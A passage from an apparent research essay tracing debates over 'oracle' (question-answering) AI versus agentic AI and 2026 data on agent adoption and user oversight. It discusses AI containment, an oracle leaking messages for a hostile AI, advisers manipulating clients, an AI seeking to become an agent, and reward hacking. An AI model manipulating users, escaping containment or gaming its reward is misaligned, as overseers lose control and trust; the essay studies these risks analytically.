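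The commenter who had objected to the pixels thought Byrnes was ignoring the main difficulty, because building an oracle that isn't secretly an agent might be as hard as any other problem in AI safety. Byrnes replied that he had assumed a solution on purpose, because he only wanted to refute the claim that oracles weren't worth pursuing since they couldn't compete. He wasn't arguing that safe oracles would be easy to build, or even easier than safe agents. He tentatively thought that some methods might produce a safe oracle without also producing a safe agent. His example was self-supervised learning, in which a program learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts.

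They also disagreed about the long-term goal. Byrnes had written that nobody took the idea of a benevolent AI dictator seriously anymore. The commenter hoped that somebody did, because a single dominant AI seemed to be the only lasting arrangement. People with private oracles might hold out for a while, the commenter argued, but an unrestricted agent would essentially always be more capable than a person working with an oracle. Byrnes called this enlightening and amended his post to argue that people who wanted such a dictator should still support oracle research, since an oracle could help them design it.

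Byrnes made a larger concession to the commenter who had quoted Sotala. He had argued that one agreement would be easier to reach than another, but he accepted that this was "moot" if both were impossible. He asked the commenter what a good long-term outcome would look like. The commenter had "no idea", and preferred that people pursue many kinds of basic safety research while gaining influence in the organisations that would later make the decisions.

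In 2022, Byrnes added a note at the top of the post warning that it was old, contained some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". He didn't identify the errors, so it is unclear which of the five arguments he had abandoned.

### Using an oracle for six months

Byrnes wanted an arrangement that many owners would keep to for a long time. A different answer is that if one careful group can use an oracle briefly to solve the larger problem, the oracle doesn't need to outcompete other systems. For example, the group might ask it how to build a safe agent and finish the work before anyone else had a comparable machine.

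A way of using oracles that would be hopeless as a permanent arrangement might be a reasonable risk to take for six months. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody builds and releases a dangerous agent, the chance that nobody does is about 74% over six months (0.95⁶), but only about 0.2% over ten years (0.95¹²⁰).

Part of this idea appeared in the 2017 paper *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, which suggests that an oracle could help researchers solve difficult technical and conceptual problems in designing independent agents. The paper concentrates on the more modest goal of reliable software for mathematical calculations. The idea that only one group should have the oracle, and only for a short time, came up in an online discussion in January 2018.

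The discussion took place under *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post that advised focusing on technical rather than political ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Sotala objected that oracle research showed why this advice was dangerous. Researchers had looked for ways to make an AI want to stay in its box, but their work would be useless if other people had reasons to let their own AIs out.

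Another participant replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution to oracle research already knew that the world would end if several organisations had oracles for a significant amount of time. These researchers were really asking whether a group with "the only Oracle AI for six months" could use it to save the world.

Sotala answered that their papers didn't reflect this. He listed four, published between 2010 and 2016, including *Thinking inside the box*, and said that as far as he could find, they discussed only whether people could contain an AI. To him, the conclusion of *Thinking inside the box* even seemed to suggest that people might be safe if researchers overcame the technical problems.

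The participant then narrowed the claim to people who had made useful advances, who in the participant's view included Armstrong. The participant maintained that all of them wanted a safe oracle so they could quickly gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop them, and use it to reach a good future. Nobody could have written this in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, so the evidence would be in blog posts or private correspondence. Researchers also had a reason not to discuss it publicly, because it sounded too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

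Sotala found this plausible and acknowledged that the participant was better placed to know what the researchers thought. But he was frustrated that public discussion still treated the difficulty of confining a superintelligence as the main objection to oracles, when he found the argument about owners much more convincing.

The participant's claim is hard to test because researchers who kept this plan private would have published the same papers as researchers who had never thought of it. The participant offered to consider counterexamples but quoted nobody who had stated the plan, and Armstrong did not state it in his own posts about tools and agents. There is some indirect evidence that Armstrong wanted to use oracles for AI safety research. His example of choosing among a million projects was about AI safety projects, and the best entries in his contest used an oracle to speed up difficult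 human work. But neither use requires that only one group have an oracle, or that the group give it up after six months.

The plan would also be difficult to carry out. The group would need a lead of at least six months over everyone else, and Sotala pointed out that trying to be first creates a race, which leaves less time for safety. The oracle would have to be well trained already, because a trial that takes a year to score can't be used to train it in six months. A design for a safe agent would also be long and detailed. A low-bandwidth oracle that gives five bits at a time, or about one letter, would need 30,000 answers to give a design of 30,000 letters, and Armstrong's rules are meant to prevent an oracle from spelling out a message in this way. A counterfactual oracle could give the whole design at once, but long answers are the most vulnerable to cousin_it's objection about messages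 from a hostile AI.

Even if all this went well, the group would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and nothing in the plan would prevent it from keeping the oracle after the six months ended.

### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, came closest to denying that there would be much pressure to build powerful general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each performing a limited range of tasks. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything that people expected from one superintelligent agent. Agents would be one kind of product, but progress would not depend on them.

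*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It might understand hundreds of languages and handle complicated puns better than any human translator, but it would only translate. It wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

Drexler's model offers a reply to Gwern's argument that systems become more intelligent when they can choose their own designs and training. Drexler assigned those choices to the development process. Separate programs could automate parts of AI research and produce better systems without any one of them modifying itself or acting freely in the world.

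Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow this research down, because people could guide and monitor it from outside the central loop. If programs run a thousand experiments an hour and a person reads the results each evening, the person doesn't delay any of them. But an experiment that goes wrong in the morning may continue until the evening. Drexler separated basic research from applications in the outside world, which he said raise different concerns. His answer therefore works better for a laboratory than for missile defence, where a mistake causes damage immediately.

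He claimed that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm may need a program that places orders within microseconds, but it doesn't decide every microsecond which markets to enter, so removing its managers from that decision would save very little time. This argument concerns only speed, so it does not rule out Sotala's example of a company that keeps its managers but always follows its AI adviser. Those managers would defer to the adviser because its advice was better than their own judgement, even if they had plenty of time.

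Drexler had a separate answer to the fear that an adviser would manipulate its clients. He distinguished between choosing advice by the results it will actually bring and choosing it by the results it would bring if the client took it. Suppose plan A would produce a benefit of 10 but the client is only 50% likely to accept it, while plan B would produce 6 and the client is certain to accept it. An adviser using the first method would recommend plan B, because its expected benefit is 6 and plan A's is 5. An adviser using the second would recommend plan A, because it would produce more if accepted.

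| Plan | Benefit if the client follows it | Chance that the client accepts | Expected result of recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| B | 6 | 100% | 6 |

An adviser that maximises actual results will recommend B. It could do even better by making A irresistible to the client, since that would raise the expected result towards 10. An adviser that scores each plan as if the client will follow it ranks A first and gains nothing from persuasion. It can show the client both plans with their likely costs, benefits and risks.

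This answers Armstrong's warning about irresistible plans, but not the whole planning argument. The adviser could still rank "Turn me into an agent" first if it scores that plan on the assumption that someone carries it out, though the client could then see the plan and refuse.

Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". A company whose AI tells people what they want to hear may attract more clients than one whose AI is honest. He also accepted that advanced services could make it easier to develop dangerous agents. He thought agents that can extensively modify themselves would become easier to build but less useful, and that some people might build them anyway. He expected this to happen in a world that already had superintelligent services, which could help limit the danger.

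Drexler later put the risk more strongly. In a passage quoted in the discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that in the world his model anticipates, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge easily, "and perhaps unavoidably". One participant in that discussion thought people would inevitably adapt oracles into agents, but did not think this was a reason to stop the research. Another argued that anyone who knows how to build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous one, so the objection applies to almost every approach to AI safety. Drexler's hope therefore rests mainly on safe services arriving before dangerous agents do, which could happen despite some pressure to build agents, as long as that pressure stays weak for long enough.

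### Predictors inside agents

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave the clearest reply to the capability argument but conceded nearly all of the demand argument. When asked in 2023 about Gwern's essay, he agreed that agents would be useful, that people would build them and that humans need not always stay in the loop. He didn't think people could get the same economic benefits from tools alone. He described the relation between tools and agents as specialisation more than competition.

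Barak was thinking of large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large fixed collection. Developers then turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent, using written instructions and a smaller amount of further training. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and the later additions a light "adapter". He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computing power in systems like OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An agent that trades shares might therefore get most of its intelligence from a program that had only learned to predict text.

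Gwern had stressed how much a program can learn by acting and seeing the result. Barak answered that this is too slow for the largest models. If a model needs 3.6 trillion small adjustments during training and has to act and wait one second for a reward before each one, training would take about 114,000 years. Programs that practise in many simulations at once can learn much faster, so the difficulty is greatest for tasks that developers can't simulate well.

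If Barak is right, an oracle need not be much less intelligent than an agent, because both can use the same predictor. But his figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. It measures computing power, and a little extra training can greatly change what a system can do. It also describes one generation of models, and the predictor's share of computing power would fall if developers did more training by trial and error.

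A commenter agreed that learning to predict text mostly produces intelligence without agency, but said that people can easily turn the resulting system into an agent and have a competitive reason to do so. The commenter's example was AutoGPT, a program that has a language model break a goal into tasks and then attempt them. The commenter also argued that training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks would develop agency and an understanding of the world together. Barak had already said that people could build agents from predictors, so he did not dispute that point. They still disagreed about how much follows from the fact that the predictor supplies most of such an agent's capabilities.

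Barak's figures are a problem for Byrnes, who had hoped for a technical barrier between oracles and forbidden agents but admitted that it might be low. If the adapter takes only a thousandth of the computing power, a developer who spent $100 million on computing for a predictor could turn it into an agent for about $100,000 more. That price would hardly stop anyone who had a copy of the predictor. Keeping it an oracle would depend almost entirely on who could get a copy and whether anyone enforced the rules on its use.

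## Have users and companies moved from AI that answers to AI that acts?

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky wrote that advanced AI would probably be a tool, Ben West asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how that prediction had turned out. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and it mostly answered questions at the time. One reader gave Karnofsky credit for expecting something like it so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because companies were turning such systems into agents as fast as they could. Another was "tempted to call it a wash". This reader thought supporters of tool AI had not expected one program to be useful for so many things, but was also surprised that a program could be so capable with so little agency.

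A third reader expected companies to build agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. The reader would admit to having been very wrong if, after another five years, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete" and could not take a long series of actions without a person. The five years end in 2028, but newer products have already ruled this out. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a regular study of how people use the company's Claude models, reports that by June 2026 the models could work by themselves for hours.

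There is now enough evidence to test the demand argument, at least for users and firms.

### Agents on sale

Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), people who connect Muse to their email, bank accounts and other services can ask it, for free, to fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that the agent suggests ideas of its own.

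OpenAI unveiled a rival called Dots three weeks later. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, which it uses to answer emails, book tickets and run other errands through its user's accounts (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). OpenAI first offered Dots only to people paying $100 a month, then on 2 December extended them to its $20 subscription and, for the first time, to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). These products are much more like the taxi that one LessWrong reader imagined in 2012 than like Google Maps.

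Many people have tried AI agents. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, a little under 3% of the population, set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). More than a billion people worldwide use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Muse also started more slowly than Meta's earlier app Threads, with about 500,000 users in its first week compared with 100 million for Threads in five days. But using an agent takes more trust than joining Threads, because an agent is not much use until someone gives it access to an inbox or a bank account.

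Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot, an agent that SpaceX introduced in August, had 800,000 paying users a week by early November. This is stronger evidence of regular use than a count of free accounts, which people may open and rarely use.

### Few people, a lot of text

Companies have gone further than consumers. Researchers from OpenAI and three American universities compared the use of ChatGPT with that of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. They measured each product's output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) and Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* give these results:

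| Group | Share of people who use the agent | Agent's share of all output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consumers | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | About 17% | 63% |
| OpenAI employees | Nearly everyone | 99.8% |

Whether outside organisations have "moved to agents" depends on whether one counts users or text. Suppose a firm has 1,000 users, of whom 170 use only the agent and 830 only the chatbot. If the agent produces 63% of the text, each agent user accounts on average for about eight times as much text as each chatbot user. Agents produce more text because they write code, test it and try again, while a chatbot's answer may be a single paragraph.

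OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short response can be very useful and a long one may add little. Counting users instead ignores the size of their requests, so someone who asks for a synonym counts the same as someone who delegates a day's work. Large requests are becoming more common. The share of users who gave Codex a task that would take a person a full workday grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

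The change has been quick by either measure. In August 2025, hardly any of these organisations' users had taken up Codex. It spread first among programmers, whose work is easy to test, and then to other departments. Between February and June 2026, weekly users in companies grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and fivefold among engineers. The legal figure is so high partly because few lawyers used it to begin with. OpenAI also found that many ordinary firms still seemed to rely on simple chat assistants.

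Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, has a similar range of uses. The Decoder reported on a sample of 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, covering more than 600,000 organisations. About half the sessions involved business operations or text, such as reports, checklists and presentations. People handed over routine office work more often than the major strategic decisions that Sotala worried about.

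OpenAI presents its own staff as a preview of how others might use agents once cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. The Next Web cautions that adoption by staff is not the same as organic demand, which seems fair, since their employer sells agents. But for the first few months after Codex came out, the staff still used ChatGPT by default, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Working for the company that made the agent was evidently not enough to make them prefer it. They may have switched later because Codex improved, though their employer may also have encouraged them more.

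### How much people still ask

Answering questions is still a very large part of what AI does. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, taken from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. In that study, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". Among work messages, 56% were "doing". OpenAI's figures from August 2026 follow the same pattern. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere, and "asking" is still the largest category outside work.

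These categories only roughly match oracles and agents. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task. Drafting an email counts, even if the user then edits it and sends it themselves. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could do that. But the figures leave out Codex and company accounts, where people use agents most, so they can't show what fraction of all AI use is question answering.

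Anthropic's Economic Index instead counts a conversation as "automation" if the user delegates a task with little further input, and as "augmentation" if the user and the AI work on it together or the user is learning or checking something. The first figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The others come from a later edition of the index, which compares conversations from November 2025 with those in the previous report.

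| Edition | Working with the user | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 (November 2025 data) | 52% | 45% |

Evidence from September 2025 suggested that users were moving steadily towards delegation. But in a sample of a million conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that collaboration with Claude had increased slightly again, because more people were using it to learn things or check their work. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to hand over a task outright.

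But this series covers only the chat service, so it misses a shift in programming. Work that people used to do together with Claude in the chat window has been moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where they delegate more of it. "Automation" also doesn't mean that the AI acts, since "translate this document" counts as automation but only requires the AI to return text.

Businesses delegate more than consumers do. Many build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, and Anthropic found that automated use was still dominant there in November 2025. It fell sharply in the February 2026 sample, so businesses have not moved steadily in one direction either. Two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share over those three months. One was sales work, such as finding potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring markets and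 proposing investments, which is close to the trading software that Yudkowsky used as an example in 2012.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Someone who buys an agent can still insist on approving everything it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined whether people do this, using data from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

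This is some of the best evidence for the demand argument, because these users had to change a setting to give the agent more autonomy. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) The experienced users had stopped approving each step in advance and instead watched for mistakes. Sotala had described this move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for robotic weapons.

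Gwern's argument about slow reviewers helps explain why. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, approvals alone take more than half an hour. People were at least somewhat involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks sent through the programming interface, but in 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may also come from more experienced users.

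Most users still let agents work alone only for short periods. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth did not jump when Anthropic released better models, so the company concluded that its existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

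Anthropic also examined a random sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through the programming interface. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action separately, so it would miss a person who reviewed the finished work later. The sample also predates Muse and Dots, which are designed to send emails and spend money.

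*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that some heavy users complained of exhaustion from trying to follow several fast agents at once. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, said he got more done with agents but found managing them stressful in a way that ordinary hard work was not. Tired supervisors can run fewer agents or check them less carefully, and the demand argument implies that many will check less.

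### Mathematics as question answering

In mathematics, AI often works much more like an oracle. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. People posed the problems, the models wrote proofs, and human judges marked the proofs.

People and AI can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This matters for the demand argument because Gwern's calculation assumed a slow human reviewer. If a computer can check an answer in minutes, the AI's owner gains little by skipping the check. People must still confirm that the code states the theorem they meant, but this usually takes much less work than following the whole proof. A proof in ordinary language, like the ones from the Olympiad, still needs a human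 judge.

Mathematics also suits an oracle because a correct proof is all the mathematician needs, whereas a traveller who gets perfect advice about flights still has to book one. Demand for agents should therefore be strongest where acting on an answer is tedious, and weakest where people mainly want to know something. Many people mainly want information. OpenAI told Forlini that ChatGPT now receives about a fifth as many search queries as Google.

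What Claude produces in chat and Cowork supports this. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

### What has slowed agents down

Cost was the most visible obstacle in late 2026. Elon Musk called the cost of running Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and Forlini reported that he seemed to be reducing the computing power available to each user. OpenAI's Adam Fry admitted that Dots were also "on the compute heavy side" and said that offering them to most subscribers would require an efficiency breakthrough. A month later, OpenAI said it had made one. It had begun sending easier tasks to smaller models, and a new model cost about a seventh as much as the original on the harder everyday tasks. Cost delayed the $20 version of Dots by about two months.

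Safety concerns had even less effect on the launch itself. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled Dots less than a day after delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety. The agents ran on the existing model. Gwern had allowed that such fears might slow agents down, but in this case OpenAI held back a more capable model and still put the agents on sale. This is only one case, and a serious accident involving someone's bank account could lead to a different result.

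### Did users ask for agents?

High adoption does not show that users wanted agents, because companies might have built them for their own reasons and then promoted them until people gave in. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, gives both explanations, that users want agents and that investors are excited about them.

Good evidence suggests that companies pushed agents. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". Yet in August 2025 almost nobody in the outside organisations that OpenAI studied was using its agent. Meta also has an obvious motive, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg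 says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Other companies then had a reason to follow Meta, whether or not their own customers had asked for agents.

But some users wanted agents before these companies were selling them. In an online discussion a few years ago, one participant argued that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, since they "react to stimuli, then go silent again". Another answered that people had connected OpenAI's model to a command line and tried to make it act by itself within weeks of gaining access in June 2020. They were partly talking about different things, since the first was looking for a drive in the model itself and the second was describing what people did with it. The demand argument depends only on what people did. More recently, Muse followed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works in much the same way but is harder for ordinary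 people to use. Enthusiasts like these are evidence of demand, though they may want things that most people don't.

How much people delegate also varies by product. When people write a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Anthropic rated the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found that it was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code even when the same class of model did the work. Companies may be able to increase delegation by offering a different product, or people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex also share their underlying models, much as Barak's account of agents would suggest, so comparing the models cannot settle which explanation is right.

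An experiment could test whether users prefer agents or are responding to promotion. A company could give randomly chosen users the same model as a chatbot, as an agent or as both, and record which they still used after several months. If people with both kept choosing the agent for tasks the chatbot could also help with, they would evidently prefer it. If they went back to the chatbot once the advertising stopped, the early usage numbers for agents would mostly reflect promotion.

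Default settings offer an easier test of what users want. Claude Code's users had to turn approvals off themselves, so the rise from 20% to over 40% is hard to attribute to marketing alone. If a company made full autonomy the default, the number of people who left it on would be much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

People's wishes are mixed. In 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted some version of meaningful work, often done together with AI, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The public might answer differently, because the respondents used Claude regularly and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics. The two hopes are compatible, as someone may want an agent to file expenses and an oracle to discuss a difficult decision.

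Whether users pay a price that covers the cost would be the hardest test for companies to influence. If an agent cost $30 a month to run and sold for $20, a million subscribers would show that people value it at $20 or more, but investors would be paying the other $10. Grok Bot's 800,000 paying users are in roughly this position, since Musk says they cost too much to serve for the revenue they bring in.

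## When did the work slow, and what reasons did researchers give?

Research on oracles slowed several years before AI agents found many users in 2025 and 2026, so the commercial success of agents can't have caused the slowdown. If researchers left oracle work because of the objection, they were acting on a forecast that nobody could yet check.

### Posts and papers by year

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* tag page lists 84 posts from September 2010 to November 2025. About a quarter concern "reflective oracles", imaginary devices in mathematical logic that share little with question-answering machines except the name. Leaving out those posts, two duplicates and a post about blockchains gives 49 posts up to the end of 2023. The table shows them alongside the main work on oracles and the main statements of the objection.

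| Year | Tagged posts | By Armstrong | Main work on oracles | Main statements of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 2011 | 3 | 2 | | |
| 2012 | 3 | 1 | *Thinking inside the box* | Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky; *Tools versus agents* |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | Armstrong's companion paper | |
| 2014 | 2 | 0 | | *Tools want to become agents* |
| 2015 | 5 | 4 | *An Oracle standard trick* | |
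| 2016 | 2 | 2 | *Three Oracle designs* | Gwern's essay; Sotala's scenarios |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | First version of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper | |
| 2018 | 4 | 1 | *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* | Sotala's book chapter |
| 2019 | 11 | 7 | The contest; Dai's and Byrnes's posts | |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | Contest results | |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | Holtman's counterfactual planning | |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | | |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | Rubi and Johannes's post | |

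Most of the important work came after the objection. Armstrong had published the planning argument twice before he drafted the counterfactual oracle. The busiest year for posts was 2019, three years after Gwern's essay, and a paper proposing chess as a test of the oracle approach followed in 2020. Of the tagged posts, 14 date from 2010 to 2015 and 19 from 2016 to 2020.

These numbers are rough. A post appears on the list only if somebody tagged it, and the list omits both of Armstrong's posts about tools and agents and the 2019 post on problems with counterfactual oracles. It also omits Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the oracle paper, so the zero for that year is misleading. A reminder that the contest was about to close counts as much as a new design. The list covers only one forum, though other forums seem to have had little to add. The equivalent page on the Effective Altruism Forum,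 *Oracle AI*, lists one post, from October 2022.

The number of tagged posts fell from eleven in 2019 to three in 2020 and 2021 combined. With such small numbers, a change from five posts to two means very little, but this larger fall is more likely to be meaningful. It coincided with Armstrong no longer writing tagged posts. He wrote 18 of the 33 posts up to the end of 2020, and his last, in June 2020, announced the results of his contest. The other 15 posts had 14 authors, and only Byrnes wrote more than one.

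### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had been the best-known advocate of tools, and he later explained at length why he became less confident in them. He published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, in September 2016, and a longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He never mentions the demand argument when explaining why he changed his mind about AI risk.

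Karnofsky's main reason was that few experts seemed worried about advanced AI. When he first heard about its dangers in 2007, he guessed that people with relevant knowledge had a strong counterargument they weren't bothering to make. Friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive, while none of the Singularity Institute's supporters gave him a good reason to expect agents. By 2012, his best guess was that the experts' counterargument was related to the difference between tools and agents.

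Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked in AI. He came to think that most AI researchers were uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected them to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond with anything like his distinction between tools and agents. He wrote that this made it less likely, in his mind, "that this distinction was important at all". Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterargument did not exist.

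This discovery was a good reason to stop believing that experts had an unstated argument for tools, but a weak reason to think the argument was wrong. Researchers who had never considered the danger would not have used the distinction between tools and agents even if it was sound. The discovery mattered more for Karnofsky than it would have for most people, because he had relied on the distinction partly to explain what the experts thought.

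Karnofsky also gave two technical reasons. First, he had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and thought it might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. Second, both reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to produce systems whose reasoning people could hardly inspect. In 2012, he had expected people to be able to see why a tool ranked one plan above another. If they can't, they have to take the ranking on trust. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. In 2016, he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not say that tools had no potential.

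These reasons concern what developers can build, not what customers want. They are closest to the capability argument, but Karnofsky and Gwern disagreed on one point. Karnofsky thought agents might be easier to build than tools, while Gwern conceded that they were harder but expected them to win anyway. The development of large language models was later evidence for Gwern's view that agents are harder to build, at least for a while, because developers first trained the models to predict text and then turned them into agents. Karnofsky's worry about inspecting a system's reasoning has held up better, but it applies to agents too, so it weakens the case for tools without giving a reason to prefer agents.

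### Armstrong turns to human preferences

Karnofsky never worked on oracles, so Armstrong's reasons matter more for the history of the research. In June 2019, Armstrong published an agenda for working out what a person wants and expressing it as a utility function that an AI could safely pursue. He explained it that September in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

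Under the agenda, researchers would identify the mental models that people use when they compare situations, such as being rich and being poor, and then combine those comparisons into one overall preference. Armstrong thought the hardest problem was that people have no settled view about situations they have never considered. For example, if a country elects somebody dubious who starts to behave like a dictator, citizens may not know whether to treat this as tyranny they should resist or as ordinary democratic politics they should put up with until the next election.

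An oracle mostly avoids this problem, because people decide what to do with its answers. Armstrong recognised this advantage in the agenda, where he described a tool as leaving such judgements to the people who contain it and choose its questions. But he expected more powerful AI to put people in situations they had never faced, where their judgement would be less reliable and they would be easier to manipulate. He thought this transition might happen without anyone noticing, and he wanted researchers to have worked on the underlying problems by then. He also allowed that tools might fail altogether, or might work only once those problems had been solved.

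In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong distinguished "actual alignment", meaning an AI whose goals really match ours, from a good outcome reached through "tool AIs or software as a service". The second phrase probably refers to proposals like Drexler's. He argued that anyone who achieved actual alignment would have to solve nearly all the problems on his list, directly or indirectly. This is the nearest he came to explaining why oracles were not enough. He was concerned that containment postpones the main problem, and he did not mention owners who would prefer an agent.

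After writing the agenda, Armstrong kept working on oracles alongside it for at least half a year. Five of his tagged posts, including the contest announcement, date from July to December 2019. But his attention seems to have shifted. In January 2020 he gave a talk in Oxford on what human preferences are and how to code them (Armstrong, 2020). He took almost a year to grade the contest, and apologised for being so slow.

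In February 2022, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman started Aligned AI, a company that EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes as trying to reduce the danger from AI through "value extrapolation", which means extending a goal from the situations in which an AI learned it to new ones. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he described an AI rewarded for pictures of smiling people. In its training, every smiling picture has the word "happy" written on it, and every other picture has the word "sad". If the AI later learns to change the text, it could write "happy" on a picture of someone miserable and collect the reward. Armstrong wanted the AI to notice that the word and the smile no longer go together, and to consider both as possible versions of its goal.

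Armstrong told AXRP that he saw this problem as "the very center" of preventing disaster from AI. He argued that as an AI becomes more capable, its picture of the world also changes, and goals defined in terms of the old picture can go badly wrong.

Readers of the company's announcement asked Armstrong what had changed. A reply in the discussion under *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, evidently by him, gives two reasons. The first is that value extrapolation felt central to the problem "in the way that other approaches didn't", so any progress on it would be progress on AI safety in general, and finding one error would not make all the work useless. The second is that he had already worked out some of the key ideas, which suggested that more progress was possible.

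The remark about a single error fits the counterfactual oracle quite well. The oracle's mathematics was sound, but cousin_it found a way for a hostile AI to send messages through it, and Armstrong wrote three posts about this and related dangers in November and December 2019. However, Armstrong did not say which approaches he meant, and he had worked on many besides the counterfactual oracle.

Armstrong may not have thought he was abandoning his earlier work. In a March 2022 question-and-answer session, *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, he said that value extrapolation included "almost all my previous ideas", but he was answering a question about his theory of mental models, and oracles did not come up. The same session contains the clearest sign that he and his colleagues were thinking about the market. Someone who had worked with him, probably Gorman, recalled asking him how safety research would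 get into the AI that companies were building. He had answered that laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI would build it in. She then asked about "everybody else", and the company was their answer.

Under that plan, customers choose what kind of AI to build and the company tries to make it safer, so the plan would suit someone persuaded by the demand argument. It would equally suit someone who had never thought about the argument and only wanted more developers to use his methods. In any case, founding the company can't explain his change of subject, because he had published the agenda more than two years earlier.

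### Money and institutions

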